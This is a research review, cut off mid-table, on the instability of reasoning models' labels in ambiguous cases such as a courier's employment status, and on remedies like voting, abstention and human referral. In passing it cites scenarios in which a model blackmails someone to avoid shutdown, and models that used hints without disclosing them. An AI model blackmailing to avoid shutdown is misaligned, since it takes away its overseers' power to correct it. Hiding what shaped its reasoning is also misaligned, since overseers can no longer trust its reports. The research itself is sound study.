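Suppose the description of a courier's work includes a rule that she may not send a substitute, and the reasoning trace continues "so she has to accept every parcel", which isn't in the description. To check whether this assumption decided the label, a tester could resample from just before it and compare the labels reached with and without it. The tester could also add "it is not known whether she may turn parcels down" to the description and see whether the label changes.

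*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) found that models often add assumptions when they read contracts. Five models judged whether a clause from a confidentiality agreement entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither ("neutral"). One clause allowed the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement was that the recipient could use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. The correct label is "neutral", because the agreement might not state the purpose. The table shows errors as a share of all cases.

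| Model | Neutral labelled entailed | Entailed labelled neutral | Neutral labelled entailed, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.3% | 2.5% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 9.8% | 23.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.4% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.9% | 1.3% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4% | 4.2% | 42.9% |

The structured prompt, which set out steps for analysing the clause, made this error more common for every model. In another condition, the models translated the text into formal logic, and a separate program, which can't use unstated assumptions, worked out the label. Wrong "entailed" labels fell to 1–13% of cases, while wrong "neutral" labels rose to 5–27%.

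Some of these errors are arguable. The dataset's original labels reflected ordinary legal interpretation, and Wang and colleagues changed 71 of them from "entailed" to "neutral" under their stricter definition. Their two annotators agreed on only 81% of cases, and they too disagreed mostly over "entailed" and "neutral". The study compared prompts and methods, not reasoning on and off, so it shows that models add assumptions but not that longer reasoning adds more. Wardas found suspicious readings of contract terms at higher effort, which suggests that longer reasoning may add more assumptions.

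More direct evidence about length comes from factual questions. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) had 14 models reason for longer and allowed most of them to answer "I don't know". On one set of questions, gpt-oss-20b's share of wrong answers rose by about 25 percentage points at higher effort. It had declined to answer 95% of the newly wrong questions at lower effort. In one trace, it first dated an award to "maybe in 2005", then wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005" after inventing supporting details. But two models gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, mostly because they declined more often.

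Zhao and colleagues also argue that longer reasoning makes the wrong answer appear earlier. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, it first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% at high effort. But the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the answer probably appeared later when counted in tokens. The rise in confidence is more relevant to the courier. If long reasoning can make a model confident about a date without good grounds, it might do the same for who pays for her van.

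### Reopening a settled point

If reopening a settled point with a "but wait" changed the verdict, $s_t$ should be high before those words and drop after them. Continuations that don't reopen the point should then keep the original label.

Bachmann and colleagues found such drops, which they call tangents, in competition mathematics. Among traces that ended correctly, 41% of Qwen3-0.6B's and 18% of Qwen3-32B's contained a tangent and recovered from it. These rates are higher than those of the ordinary Qwen2.5 models (5% and 9.5%), but the ordinary Llama 3.1 models had rates of 33% and 40%, so the paper's conclusion that reasoning models go off on tangents more often than ordinary models holds only against Qwen2.5. *FoE* (2026) gives a formal treatment of traces that don't recover, in which further reasoning replaces a correct first solution with a wrong one.

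The courier's case has no agreed correct answer, so a tester would compare the first verdict in each trace with the last. Frequent changes within traces don't necessarily make the label less stable across runs. If 60% of first verdicts and 60% of final verdicts are "employee", two runs disagree 48% of the time on the first verdict and just as often on the final one, however many traces changed their verdict. If 90% of first verdicts but only 70% of final ones are "employee", reconsidering the case has raised the rate of disagreement between runs from 18% to 42%.

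### Answers held before the reasoning begins

Researchers test whether the answer precedes the reasoning by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the final answer from the model's internal activations. They measure its success with the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, which is 0.5 for guessing. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about the answer. Steering gives stronger evidence that this information affects the answer. Researchers alter the activations along the direction the probe found and check whether the answer changes.

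In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small ordinary models on four yes/no tasks, prompting them to think step by step. Just before the reasoning began, the AUC was above 0.99 for judging whether behaviour is socially acceptable, but only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction, where reasoning tended to help more. Steering often flipped the answer, and the models sometimes invented facts to support the new one, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

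For GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the AUC was considerably lower on three of the four tasks, and steering had almost no effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a model that decides whether to intervene. The AUC was 0.997 with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it was 0.66 before the reasoning began, barely above a baseline that used only the text, and rose to 0.98 by the end.

Other reasoning models do seem to decide early on some tasks. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict, before a reasoning model wrote a word, whether it would call an external tool. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of these choices, depending on the model and task, and the trace often contained a rationalisation of the change. How early an answer can be predicted also depends on the question's difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana,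 Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B early in the trace on questions that mainly need recall. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started out much less accurate and improved gradually. The courier's case could resemble either kind of question, since it is easy to form a first opinion about her but hard to settle her case.

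Another problem is that a probe used in the middle of a trace might detect the model's next word instead of a decision. In a courier trace, for example, it might detect only that "employee" is about to appear. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained probes on Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a candidate answer that it would later reject. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time and the final answer only 22% of the time, close to chance. The pattern reversed in a test that used Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, different questions and a different probe, so the problem may not affect every study.

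A model's leaning toward one label before it starts reasoning can't by itself explain why two identical requests get different labels. Before the model generates its first word, it has processed only the prompt, so its activations are the same in both runs apart from tiny numerical differences. Any substantial difference has to arise during sampling. An initial leaning could explain why runs agree, or why rewording the description changes the label.

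### Long traces as a sign of ambiguity

A trace may be long because the case is hard, without having made the label unstable. The best evidence that difficulty lengthens reasoning on judgement calls comes from a content moderation experiment that controlled the difficulty. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) showed 1,854 people pairs of invented social media posts and asked which post was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. The choice was easy when one post was clearly more offensive, but when both contained the same slur, people and models had to weigh other details, such as the replies.

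People took 31% longer to decide when the slurs in a pair matched, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens. The correlation between a person's response time and a model's trace length was only 0.15 to 0.19 for individual decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs. One long trace is therefore weak evidence that a case is hard, while a high average over many similar cases is much better evidence. The experiment doesn't show whether the harder choices were also less stable.

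Backtracking may also be a sign that a case is ambiguous, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded about re-checking. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially. But their results were inconsistent on whether the shift came at the same step as the backtracking or realisation, so the backtracking may only have been a sign that the model was uncertain about the question.

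Resampling can help separate the two explanations. If $s_t$ stays near 50% for 2,000 tokens while the trace goes back and forth, the case was unsettled throughout, and the trace is probably long for that reason. If $s_t$ reaches 95% and then drops to 50% after "wait", the extra reasoning unsettled the case.

### What a trace can show about a flipped verdict

A reader can check directly which facts a trace contains, where the first verdict appears, and whether the reasoning relies on anything missing from the description. If only one of two courier traces contains the assumption that she must accept every parcel, that assumption may well explain why the verdict flipped, but this difference alone doesn't establish that it does.

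The reasons a model states may have had little influence on its answer. In Macar and colleagues' hiring experiment, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. In their scenarios where a model might blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on whether it did.

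A factor can also influence the label without being mentioned in the trace. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models that had demonstrably used a hint mentioned it only 25 to 39% of the time. Checking for a mismatch between the trace and the label won't catch most such influences either. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) classifies 500 traces in which a model gave in to a misleading appeal to authority or popular opinion. On moral questions, the appeal had distorted the reasoning itself in 82% of traces. The reasoning reached the right conclusion and the final answer then contradicted it in only 16%.

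Two traces can also be very similar and still end in opposite answers. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, gave models documents that contradicted known facts and found 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs had a similarity score of 0.78, compared with 0.82 for pairs with the same answer and 0.14 for unrelated responses. In one pair, both responses described a Japanese astronomer who discovered a comet and taught guitar, but only one accepted the document's claim that he was a politician.

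This is weaker evidence of arbitrary reasoning than it looks. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, while the other told the model to rely on its own knowledge, so the same facts could justifiably lead to different answers. The similarity score also largely reflects topic, and would probably be high for "the uniform shows control" and "the uniform does not show control". In the three models that exposed their internal reasoning, that reasoning differed more between opposite answers than the user-facing explanations did. This gap came mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Someone who reads only the explanation may therefore miss where two runs diverged.

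To find out why the courier's label flipped, a tester with an open model can cut both traces after their opening sentences and sample 50 continuations from each. If 43 continuations from the opening about the uniform end in "employee" and only 15 from the opening about hours do, the openings account for much of the difference. If both give about 25, the cause lies later in the traces, and the tester can repeat the test with a later cut.

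## Reducing instability and finding the cases to refer to a person

Suppose a model labels a courier an "employee" in 70% of runs and a "contractor" in the other 30%. Most users will try changing the prompt first because it is the cheapest remedy. Running every case several times multiplies the computing cost, and having a person decide usually costs the most.

### State a convention

The user can add a default rule for evenly balanced cases to the prompt, such as treating the worker as an employee. This takes some drafting and adds a few words to each request.

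In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested a similar remedy. Five open models judged whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the tested conversations. The team then told all the models to interpret the five most disputed rules in the same way, for example narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was highest, or close to it, when the models had no such instruction. Many instructions reduced disagreement over a rule about minimising assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for a rule about desiring "solely" humanity's benefit.

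The study measured agreement between models, so it doesn't show how much a convention makes one model more consistent across repeated runs. A convention can't help with runs in which the model never treats the case as close. If the model treats her control over her hours as decisive in the 30% of traces that end in "contractor", a rule for evenly balanced cases won't apply to those traces. The wording of the convention determines the result for every close case, so someone with the authority to make that choice should write it.

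### Split the judgement into yes-or-no questions

Instead of asking about the courier's status, the user can ask three narrower questions: whether the company sets her hours, whether she must wear its uniform, and whether it forbids substitutes. A program then applies a fixed rule, such as "employee if at least two answers are yes". All three answers are in the description, so the program should label her an "employee" nearly every time.

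*Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Schaus and Ronval, 2026) applies this method to a Belgian entrance examination for engineering students. For each question, Gemini 3.8 Flash decided which criteria the handwritten answer met, and ordinary software added up the points. The system graded 435 geometry scripts four times, using 28 criteria. The pass/fail result was the same in all four runs for 94.7% of candidates. The other 23 candidates averaged 19.88 out of 40, just below the pass mark of 20.

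The model gave the same answer in all four runs for 97.07% of criterion decisions, but only 49% of candidates got the same total each time. Small changes in the total rarely altered the result because most candidates were not close to the pass mark. All four runs agreed least often on two criteria about whether a written proof was sufficient (88.3% and 91.5%). These criteria are the closest thing in the examination to a judgement about "control".

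Schaus and Ronval credit the high repeatability to splitting the grading into criteria, but they didn't have the model grade the same scripts without criteria, so the study can't show how much the splitting contributed. The model's stable grades also didn't always match the human graders'. On the geometry scripts, the two agreed on pass or fail for 92% of candidates.

Splitting the question moves the difficult choice into the list of criteria and the rule for combining the answers. If the rule required three yeses instead of two, the courier would be labeled a contractor just as consistently. The method also fails if a criterion is as vague as the original question. Asking "Does the company control her work?" would bring back the original instability, and the answer would decide the label if the others were evenly divided. The model may also answer a question differently when it sees the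 others, as the tests of rule sets showed.

### Supply decided precedents

Another option is to show the model similar cases that a tribunal or expert panel has already decided. The main drawback is having to build and maintain a library of good decisions.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, built a moderation system for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu that relies entirely on precedents. It works in four steps:

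1. A trained model extracts a structured summary of a post, including quotations that might break the rules.
2. A second model turns the summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the system retrieves the 16 most similar decided cases.
3. Each retrieved case that is similar enough votes for its own label, and the label with the most votes wins.
4. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer.

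When the policy changes, moderators update the labels in the library and leave the models unchanged. In a test, a policy revision changed the labels of 20% of 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, and average precision over four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%.

Most users would take the simpler approach of putting the retrieved cases in a language model's prompt. In the same study, a Qwen model averaged about 50% precision with only the written policy and 65% with retrieved examples. When the policy changed but the examples kept their old labels, precision fell to 54%. A change in the law would make a library of courier rulings out of date in the same way.

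These figures measure agreement with moderators, not stability. Using precedents can also shift the instability from the judgement to the search for similar cases. When general-purpose models such as GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the summaries, the five most similar cases changed between runs for 8 to 23% of posts, depending on the model and the type of post. They never changed when the specially trained extractor wrote the summaries. Lu and colleagues also warn that one mistaken ruling can dominate the vote if the library is full of near-identical cases. Where tribunals disagree, the label may depend on which rulings the search finds.

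### Take a majority vote

If these changes don't make the label stable enough, the user can run each case several times and keep the most common label. With two labels, an odd number of runs $n$, and a probability $p$ that a single run says "employee", the vote says "employee" with probability

$$V_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For the courier, the probability $p$ of an "employee" label is 0.7, so two single runs agree 58% of the time. A majority vote over five runs gives "employee" 84% of the time, so two independent five-run votes agree with probability $0.84^2 + 0.16^2$, or 73%.

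| Share of single runs with the more common label | Two single runs agree | Two 5-run votes agree | Two 21-run votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| 70% | 58% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 82% | 98% | Over 99% |

Voting therefore helps least where the model is most divided. If its runs split 50/50, voting does not make the result more stable, however many runs are included. If they split 55/45, two separate majority votes of 21 runs each still disagree 44% of the time.

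Voting makes the label more repeatable, but it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If employment lawyers are evenly split on the courier and a model outputs "employee" in 70% of runs, a 21-run vote will return "employee" about 97% of the time. Her case is just as debatable, but the output no longer shows that. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) criticises a similar step in legal interpretation, where a US judge asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". This assumes that the word has one correct meaning, and a more reliable model wouldn't make that true. Users who take a vote should therefore record the vote count as well as the winning label.

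A vote also can't correct an error that most runs share, and weighting votes by confidence did no better than a plain majority in the tests described earlier. For couriers with identical facts, storing the first decision and reusing it takes less compute and is more reliable, since separate five-run votes would still label about 16 out of 100 such couriers as contractors.

### Allow "unsure"

Adding "unsure" to the list of labels is easy and gives the model an alternative to guessing when a fact is missing, but it can make the model look less stable. For example, suppose a model splits 60/40 between "employee" and "contractor", then gives "unsure" in 30% of runs once that label is added, with the rest split as before. The chance that two runs match falls from 52% to 34%, but the chance that one run gives "employee" and the other "contractor" also falls, from 48% to 24%. The fall in contradictory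 answers matters more if every "unsure" leads to a request for information or a review, so testers should report both rates.

The model may use the option too often, as GPT-5.4 did on logic puzzles, or too rarely, as gpt-oss-20b did on factual questions at high reasoning effort. A tester should try the model on some clear cases and some with a missing fact, measure how often it uses the option, and repeat the measurement after any change in reasoning effort.

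The user can set a cutoff from labelled examples to decide which cases go to a person, rather than leaving that decision to the model. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) does this for models that pick the best of several responses. The method first narrows the responses to a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer. It then chooses from the shortlist, or abstains if it can't ensure the required level of agreement with people. Such a guarantee applies to the average over many cases, so it doesn't ensure that any particular label is correct.

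### Does stated confidence identify the doubtful cases?

The user could also ask the model to rate its confidence and have a person check the low-confidence cases. This works only if the ratings are lower when the model is more likely to be wrong.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five sets of questions with known answers. The models often stated a confidence above 85% even when they were wrong. They were well calibrated where they were accurate, but their confidence didn't fall enough on hard questions, so their calibration there was poor.

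The paper's main finding is that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident, but its comparison of low and high reasoning effort in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini gave mixed results. On graduate-level science questions, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by 5.5%. On obscure factual questions, accuracy barely rose, while the calibration error grew by much more. Averaged over all five question sets, more reasoning improved calibration. Asking the models to look for flaws in their reasoning in a second pass improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude.

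*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) seems more favourable to reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being correct averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. This is compatible with the previous result, because a model that always overstates its confidence by 20 percentage points has a perfect correlation but poor calibration. Its stated confidence is still useful for ranking cases, but a stated 90% would mean a 70% chance of being correct. Again, the comparison is between different models.

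Training may help. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence after reasoning reduced highly confident errors without lowering accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model can solve the question, from confidence after reasoning, which estimates whether its particular answer is right. In the courier case, a large rise in confidence after reasoning might mean that the model found a good argument while reasoning, or only that it settled on one side.

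Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared stated confidence with agreement between runs, and combined them into one score:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n_{\max}}{n} + \frac{1}{2}\,\bar{c}$$

Here $n_{\max}/n$ is the share of runs that gave the most common answer, and $\bar{c}$ is the average confidence stated in those runs. If two runs both give "employee" with confidences of 80% and 90%, the score is 0.93. If they disagree and the chosen label has a confidence of 90%, the score is 0.70. The table shows the AUC averaged over three open reasoning models. The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

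| Signal | Mathematics | Humanities | Law questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one run | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Agreement, two runs | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Both, two runs | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, eight runs | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Both, eight runs | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Del and colleagues recommend running the model twice and combining its stated confidence with the agreement between runs. On average, this combined score did better than either signal alone did with eight runs. On law questions, which they count among the humanities, agreement across eight runs did slightly better than the two-run combination, and stated confidence from one run was barely better than guessing. The questions were multiple-choice with accepted answers, so the signals may be even weaker on an ambiguous case like the courier's.

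### When false alarms must be very rare

Some users can act on a label only if false alarms are very rare. For example, a platform that blocks messages may want to block no more than 1% of the harmless ones. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can make a classifier perform worse when false alarms must be this rare, even if it improves overall accuracy.

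The researchers tested models on two tasks: deciding whether a text was unsafe, and deciding whether an answer contained claims that its source text didn't support (hallucinations). They ran each model with and without reasoning. For models that reason by default, they turned reasoning off by inserting an empty reasoning trace, so the weights were the same in both conditions.

Their main, token-based score is the probability the model gives to "Unsafe" when it must complete a field with "Safe" or "Unsafe", either after the trace or immediately if there is none. Normally the classifier flags a text if the score is above 0.5. At that threshold, a Llama model fine-tuned for safety caught 77% of unsafe texts with reasoning on, but it also flagged 15% of safe ones. To meet the 1% limit, the researchers raised the threshold until no more than 1% of safe texts scored above it, then measured recall,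 the share of unsafe texts still above it.

| Task and model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Safety: QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| Safety: K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| Safety: DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |
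| Hallucination: Lynx-8B | 83.0% | 71.9% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Hallucination: QwQ-32B | 85.8% | 81.4% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
| Hallucination: K2-Think | 85.7% | 83.1% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Hallucination: DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 85.0% | 81.4% | 35.0% | 51.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of these eight rows and lowered recall at the strict threshold in all eight. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to reasoning pushing scores to the extremes. With reasoning on, most scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those of many wrong answers. In one example, the model initially gave a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools a 9% probability of being unsafe. Once scams came up in the trace, the probability rose to 99%.

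Extreme scores are a problem because some safe texts end up scoring as high as clearly unsafe ones. If 50 out of 1,000 safe texts score 0.99, the threshold has to rise above 0.99 to exclude them, and every unsafe text with that score would be missed too. If the scores stayed in the right order, extreme values wouldn't matter, because the threshold could move up with them.

The paper also shows that when the model ends up flagging a safe text, the probability of "unsafe" rises steadily, on average, through the trace. Selecting traces by their final result makes this rise likely, as with the resampled traces, so the comparison of scores with reasoning on and off is more convincing.

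On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19 research, however, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall from 27% to 71% because it led to very few false alarms. Testers should therefore measure recall at the intended threshold on their own cases instead of assuming that reasoning will lower it.

A model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for the token-based score. In a separate test of QwQ-32B on safety, token-based scores gave an average recall of 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with reasoning. Stated confidence gave 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with reasoning, with zero recall on several datasets. Models tend to state round numbers, so hundreds of texts may share a score of 95, and no threshold can separate them.

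Averaging the token-based scores from runs with and without reasoning was the best remedy. For QwQ-32B on the hallucination task, this raised recall to 58.0% and kept accuracy at 86.0%, at least as good as either mode alone on both measures. The extra run without reasoning takes little compute because it produces only a label. But the method needs token probabilities and a way to turn reasoning off, so it works with open models but not with most current flagship models. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped. On one dataset, this raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%, though running without reasoning remained better overall.

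### Refer cases on which the runs disagree

A simple rule that works with any model is to run each case five times, accept the label if all five runs agree, and otherwise refer the case to a person. All five runs agree 17% of the time on a case where the model's labels split 70/30, and 59% of the time where they split 90/10. The table applies the rule to 1,000 invented cases.

| Type of case | Number | Accepted | Referred |
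|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, and the model is right in 99% of runs | 700 | 666 | 34 |
| Ambiguous, and the model splits 70/30 | 200 | 34 | 166 |
| The model is wrong in 99% of runs | 100 | 95 | 5 |

Reviewers receive 205 cases, most of them ambiguous. But the rule misses 95 of the 100 cases that the model consistently gets wrong. It also accepts 34 ambiguous cases without any sign that they were close calls.

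Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured this blind spot in ordinary models on trivia and science questions. They sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors the model repeated every time from those that varied. A method based on disagreement between samples detected the varying errors well, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUCs for the repeated errors were 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This partly follows from the definition, since repeated errors involve no disagreement. More worryingly, larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated errors.

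*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports a medical case study in which models that applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were also more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance. Referring cases to a person when answers disagree may therefore be least useful for the most consistent models, even though they look the most reliable.

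A second model can catch some of these errors. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error led Llama 3.1-70B to repeat the same one. Tan and colleagues got the best results when the checking model was larger and came from a different developer's series. Models that learned the same misconception will still agree, so it is also worth sending reviewers a random sample of the accepted cases. In the example above, 100 randomly chosen accepted cases would include about 12 consistent errors. A fuller rule for the courier's employer would refer a case if any of these holds:

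- The model answers "unsure" or names a missing fact.
- The five runs do not all agree.
- A model from another developer gives a different label.
- The case falls in the random sample.

How readily to refer cases to a person depends on the costs of wrong labels and reviews. If a wrong label costs $500, a review costs $20, and the reviewer reliably corrects errors, a review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 4%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) automates this choice for content moderation, using a separate model to estimate the chance of an error and select the cases to refer. That model needs to learn from past cases with trusted labels, which are hardest to get when the cases are ambiguous.

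Referring a case to a person doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. If 60% of employment lawyers would call the courier an employee, two lawyers picked at random will disagree 48% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows how combining human ratings into a single label can hide such splits, and often makes a model judge appear to match or surpass people. At least two reviewers should therefore label each ambiguous case separately, without seeing the model's label. If they disagree, someone with the authority to decide can make a ruling and add it to the written convention or the library of precedents, so that the next courier with the same facts gets the same answer.

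## Judging whether a reasoning model is fit for a high-stakes decision

Referring doubtful cases to a person reduces the harm an unstable model can do, but some labels will still take effect without review. Suppose a labour agency wants a model to classify 20,000 couriers a year. Whether the model is fit for that job depends on how much its errors would harm the couriers, how it compares with the officials who decide now, and what the law requires.

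### What an unstable label costs a courier

Suppose the model outputs "employee" in 30% of runs on one courier's description. If the agency decides each case from a single run, some couriers with the same facts would get holiday pay and others wouldn't, and the agency couldn't give those it refuses a reason for the difference.

A courier's label may also depend on how she tells her story, especially if the label already varies between identical runs. For the moral dilemmas that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, the predicted chance that a judgement would flip was 15 to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35 to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

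An appeal should correct mistakes, but if the agency handles it by running the model again, the courier only gets another draw. Her chance of getting "employee" at least once in $k$ attempts is $1 - 0.7^k$, which is 51% for two attempts and 83% for five. This favours couriers who keep resubmitting over those who accept the first answer. The delivery company can do the same in private by trying different descriptions of the job until one produces "contractor". Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, call this "prompt shopping". Storing the first decision stops people from getting a new answer by resubmitting the same text, but a reworded description would still be treated as a new case.

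### What a stable error costs everyone

Suppose 100 officials label 200 couriers each, and each official has a 10% chance of misreading the legal test and getting every case wrong. On average, ten officials will misread it and mislabel 2,000 couriers. Their decisions will conflict with those of the other 90, which gives lawyers and appeal bodies a reason to investigate. If a single model with the same 10% chance of misreading the test labels all 20,000 couriers, it will make the same number of errors on average. But it will mislabel either none or all of them, and if it mislabels them all, there will be no conflicting decisions to reveal the problem.

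The choice of model can decide the outcome. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment with 158,388 decisions by five AI systems. The systems advised whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can get full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time, so both would look very stable in a repeat test despite giving nearly opposite advice.

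Running a model repeatedly on the same cases also doesn't reveal errors it makes every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports tests in which models assigned 30 labels to passages from ten contracts, twelve times each. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all twelve times for 25 of the labels, and four of those answers were wrong.

### Legal questions in different formats

Some US judges have asked language models what a disputed word ordinarily means. Purushothama and colleagues tested this practice with 138 insurance scenarios, such as whether a policy that covers "landscaping" applies to a contractor who installed a trampoline. They put each scenario to 15 models in nine formats. Some formats reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the policy applied. The researchers converted the answers to "covered" or "not covered", and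 only 9 of the 2,070 model-scenario pairs had the same judgement in all nine formats.

That figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4, which gave the same judgement in at least seven formats on 125 of the 138 scenarios. The formats with "disagree" or a negation caused many of the changes in judgement, and some of these formats are hard for people too. Even without the four most disruptive formats, the judgements were unanimous for only 33% of items.

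About 30 people had judged each scenario in an earlier study. GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority view 83% of the time, using a cutoff the researchers chose to best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority 61% of the time. In one scenario, a bathtub full of paint cracked and leaked. GPT-4 strongly favoured cover under a policy for "escape of water", but only 17% of people thought the leak was covered.

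None of the 15 models was a reasoning model, and the researchers read each answer from the first token. The results are a good reason to vary the format in any test, but they don't show how a current reasoning model would perform.

### Repeating legal questions

Older models also changed their legal conclusions when given the same prompt again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) asked models which party should win in 500 hard disputes drawn from real cases. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 all gave unstable answers at temperature 0, some of them on up to half the questions.

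The National Law Review's *What 12,000 Tests Reveal About AI and Legal Consistency* (2025) describes tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Each task was run 1,000 times under settings chosen to maximise consistency. On complex tasks, consistency was 97 to 100% for multiple-choice legal knowledge, 17 to 61% for applying the law to new facts, and below 26% for finding authorities. On simpler tasks that applied the law to facts, it rose to between 62 and 92%.

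These figures overstate how often a label would change, because the study counted two answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the outcome matched. Two runs that called the courier a contractor for different reasons would count as inconsistent. The study ran each task 1,000 times, so it can only have covered a small number of legal problems, and its percentages may not apply to others.

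Newer models are often, but not always, more stable. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) reports three runs in which eight models judged whether a reply was persuasive. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs on 89.8% of items, while MiniMax-M2.5 did so on only 58.5%. The older GPT-4o-mini had a higher kappa than GPT-5.5 (0.90 versus 0.84). In one condition of the contract tests described above, GPT-5.6 Terra changed 4.4% of its labels between repeats and was 73% accurate.

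### When the better advocate wins

A courier's case usually reaches a decision-maker with arguments from both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much the quality of those arguments affects a model's verdict. The study used 15 cases on which appeal judges in the US, England and Wales, or Ireland had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Twenty judge configurations then read one argument from each side and picked a winner.

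The advocates swapped sides at random, so if argument quality made no difference, each would win about half the time. For two advocates who win $m_1$ and $m_2$ of $n$ trials, persuadability is

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

An advocate who wins 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 0.25. The average score over all pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate won 58 to 70% of the time on average. In the pair with the widest gap, the more successful advocate won from 63% to over 90% of the time. Chance explains part of the average, because a judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 with 100 trials per pair.

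In a second test, Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The table shows the results for each pair of reasoning settings.

| Judge model | Settings compared | More successful advocate won, more reasoning | Same, less reasoning | Verdict changed with order, more reasoning | Same, less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
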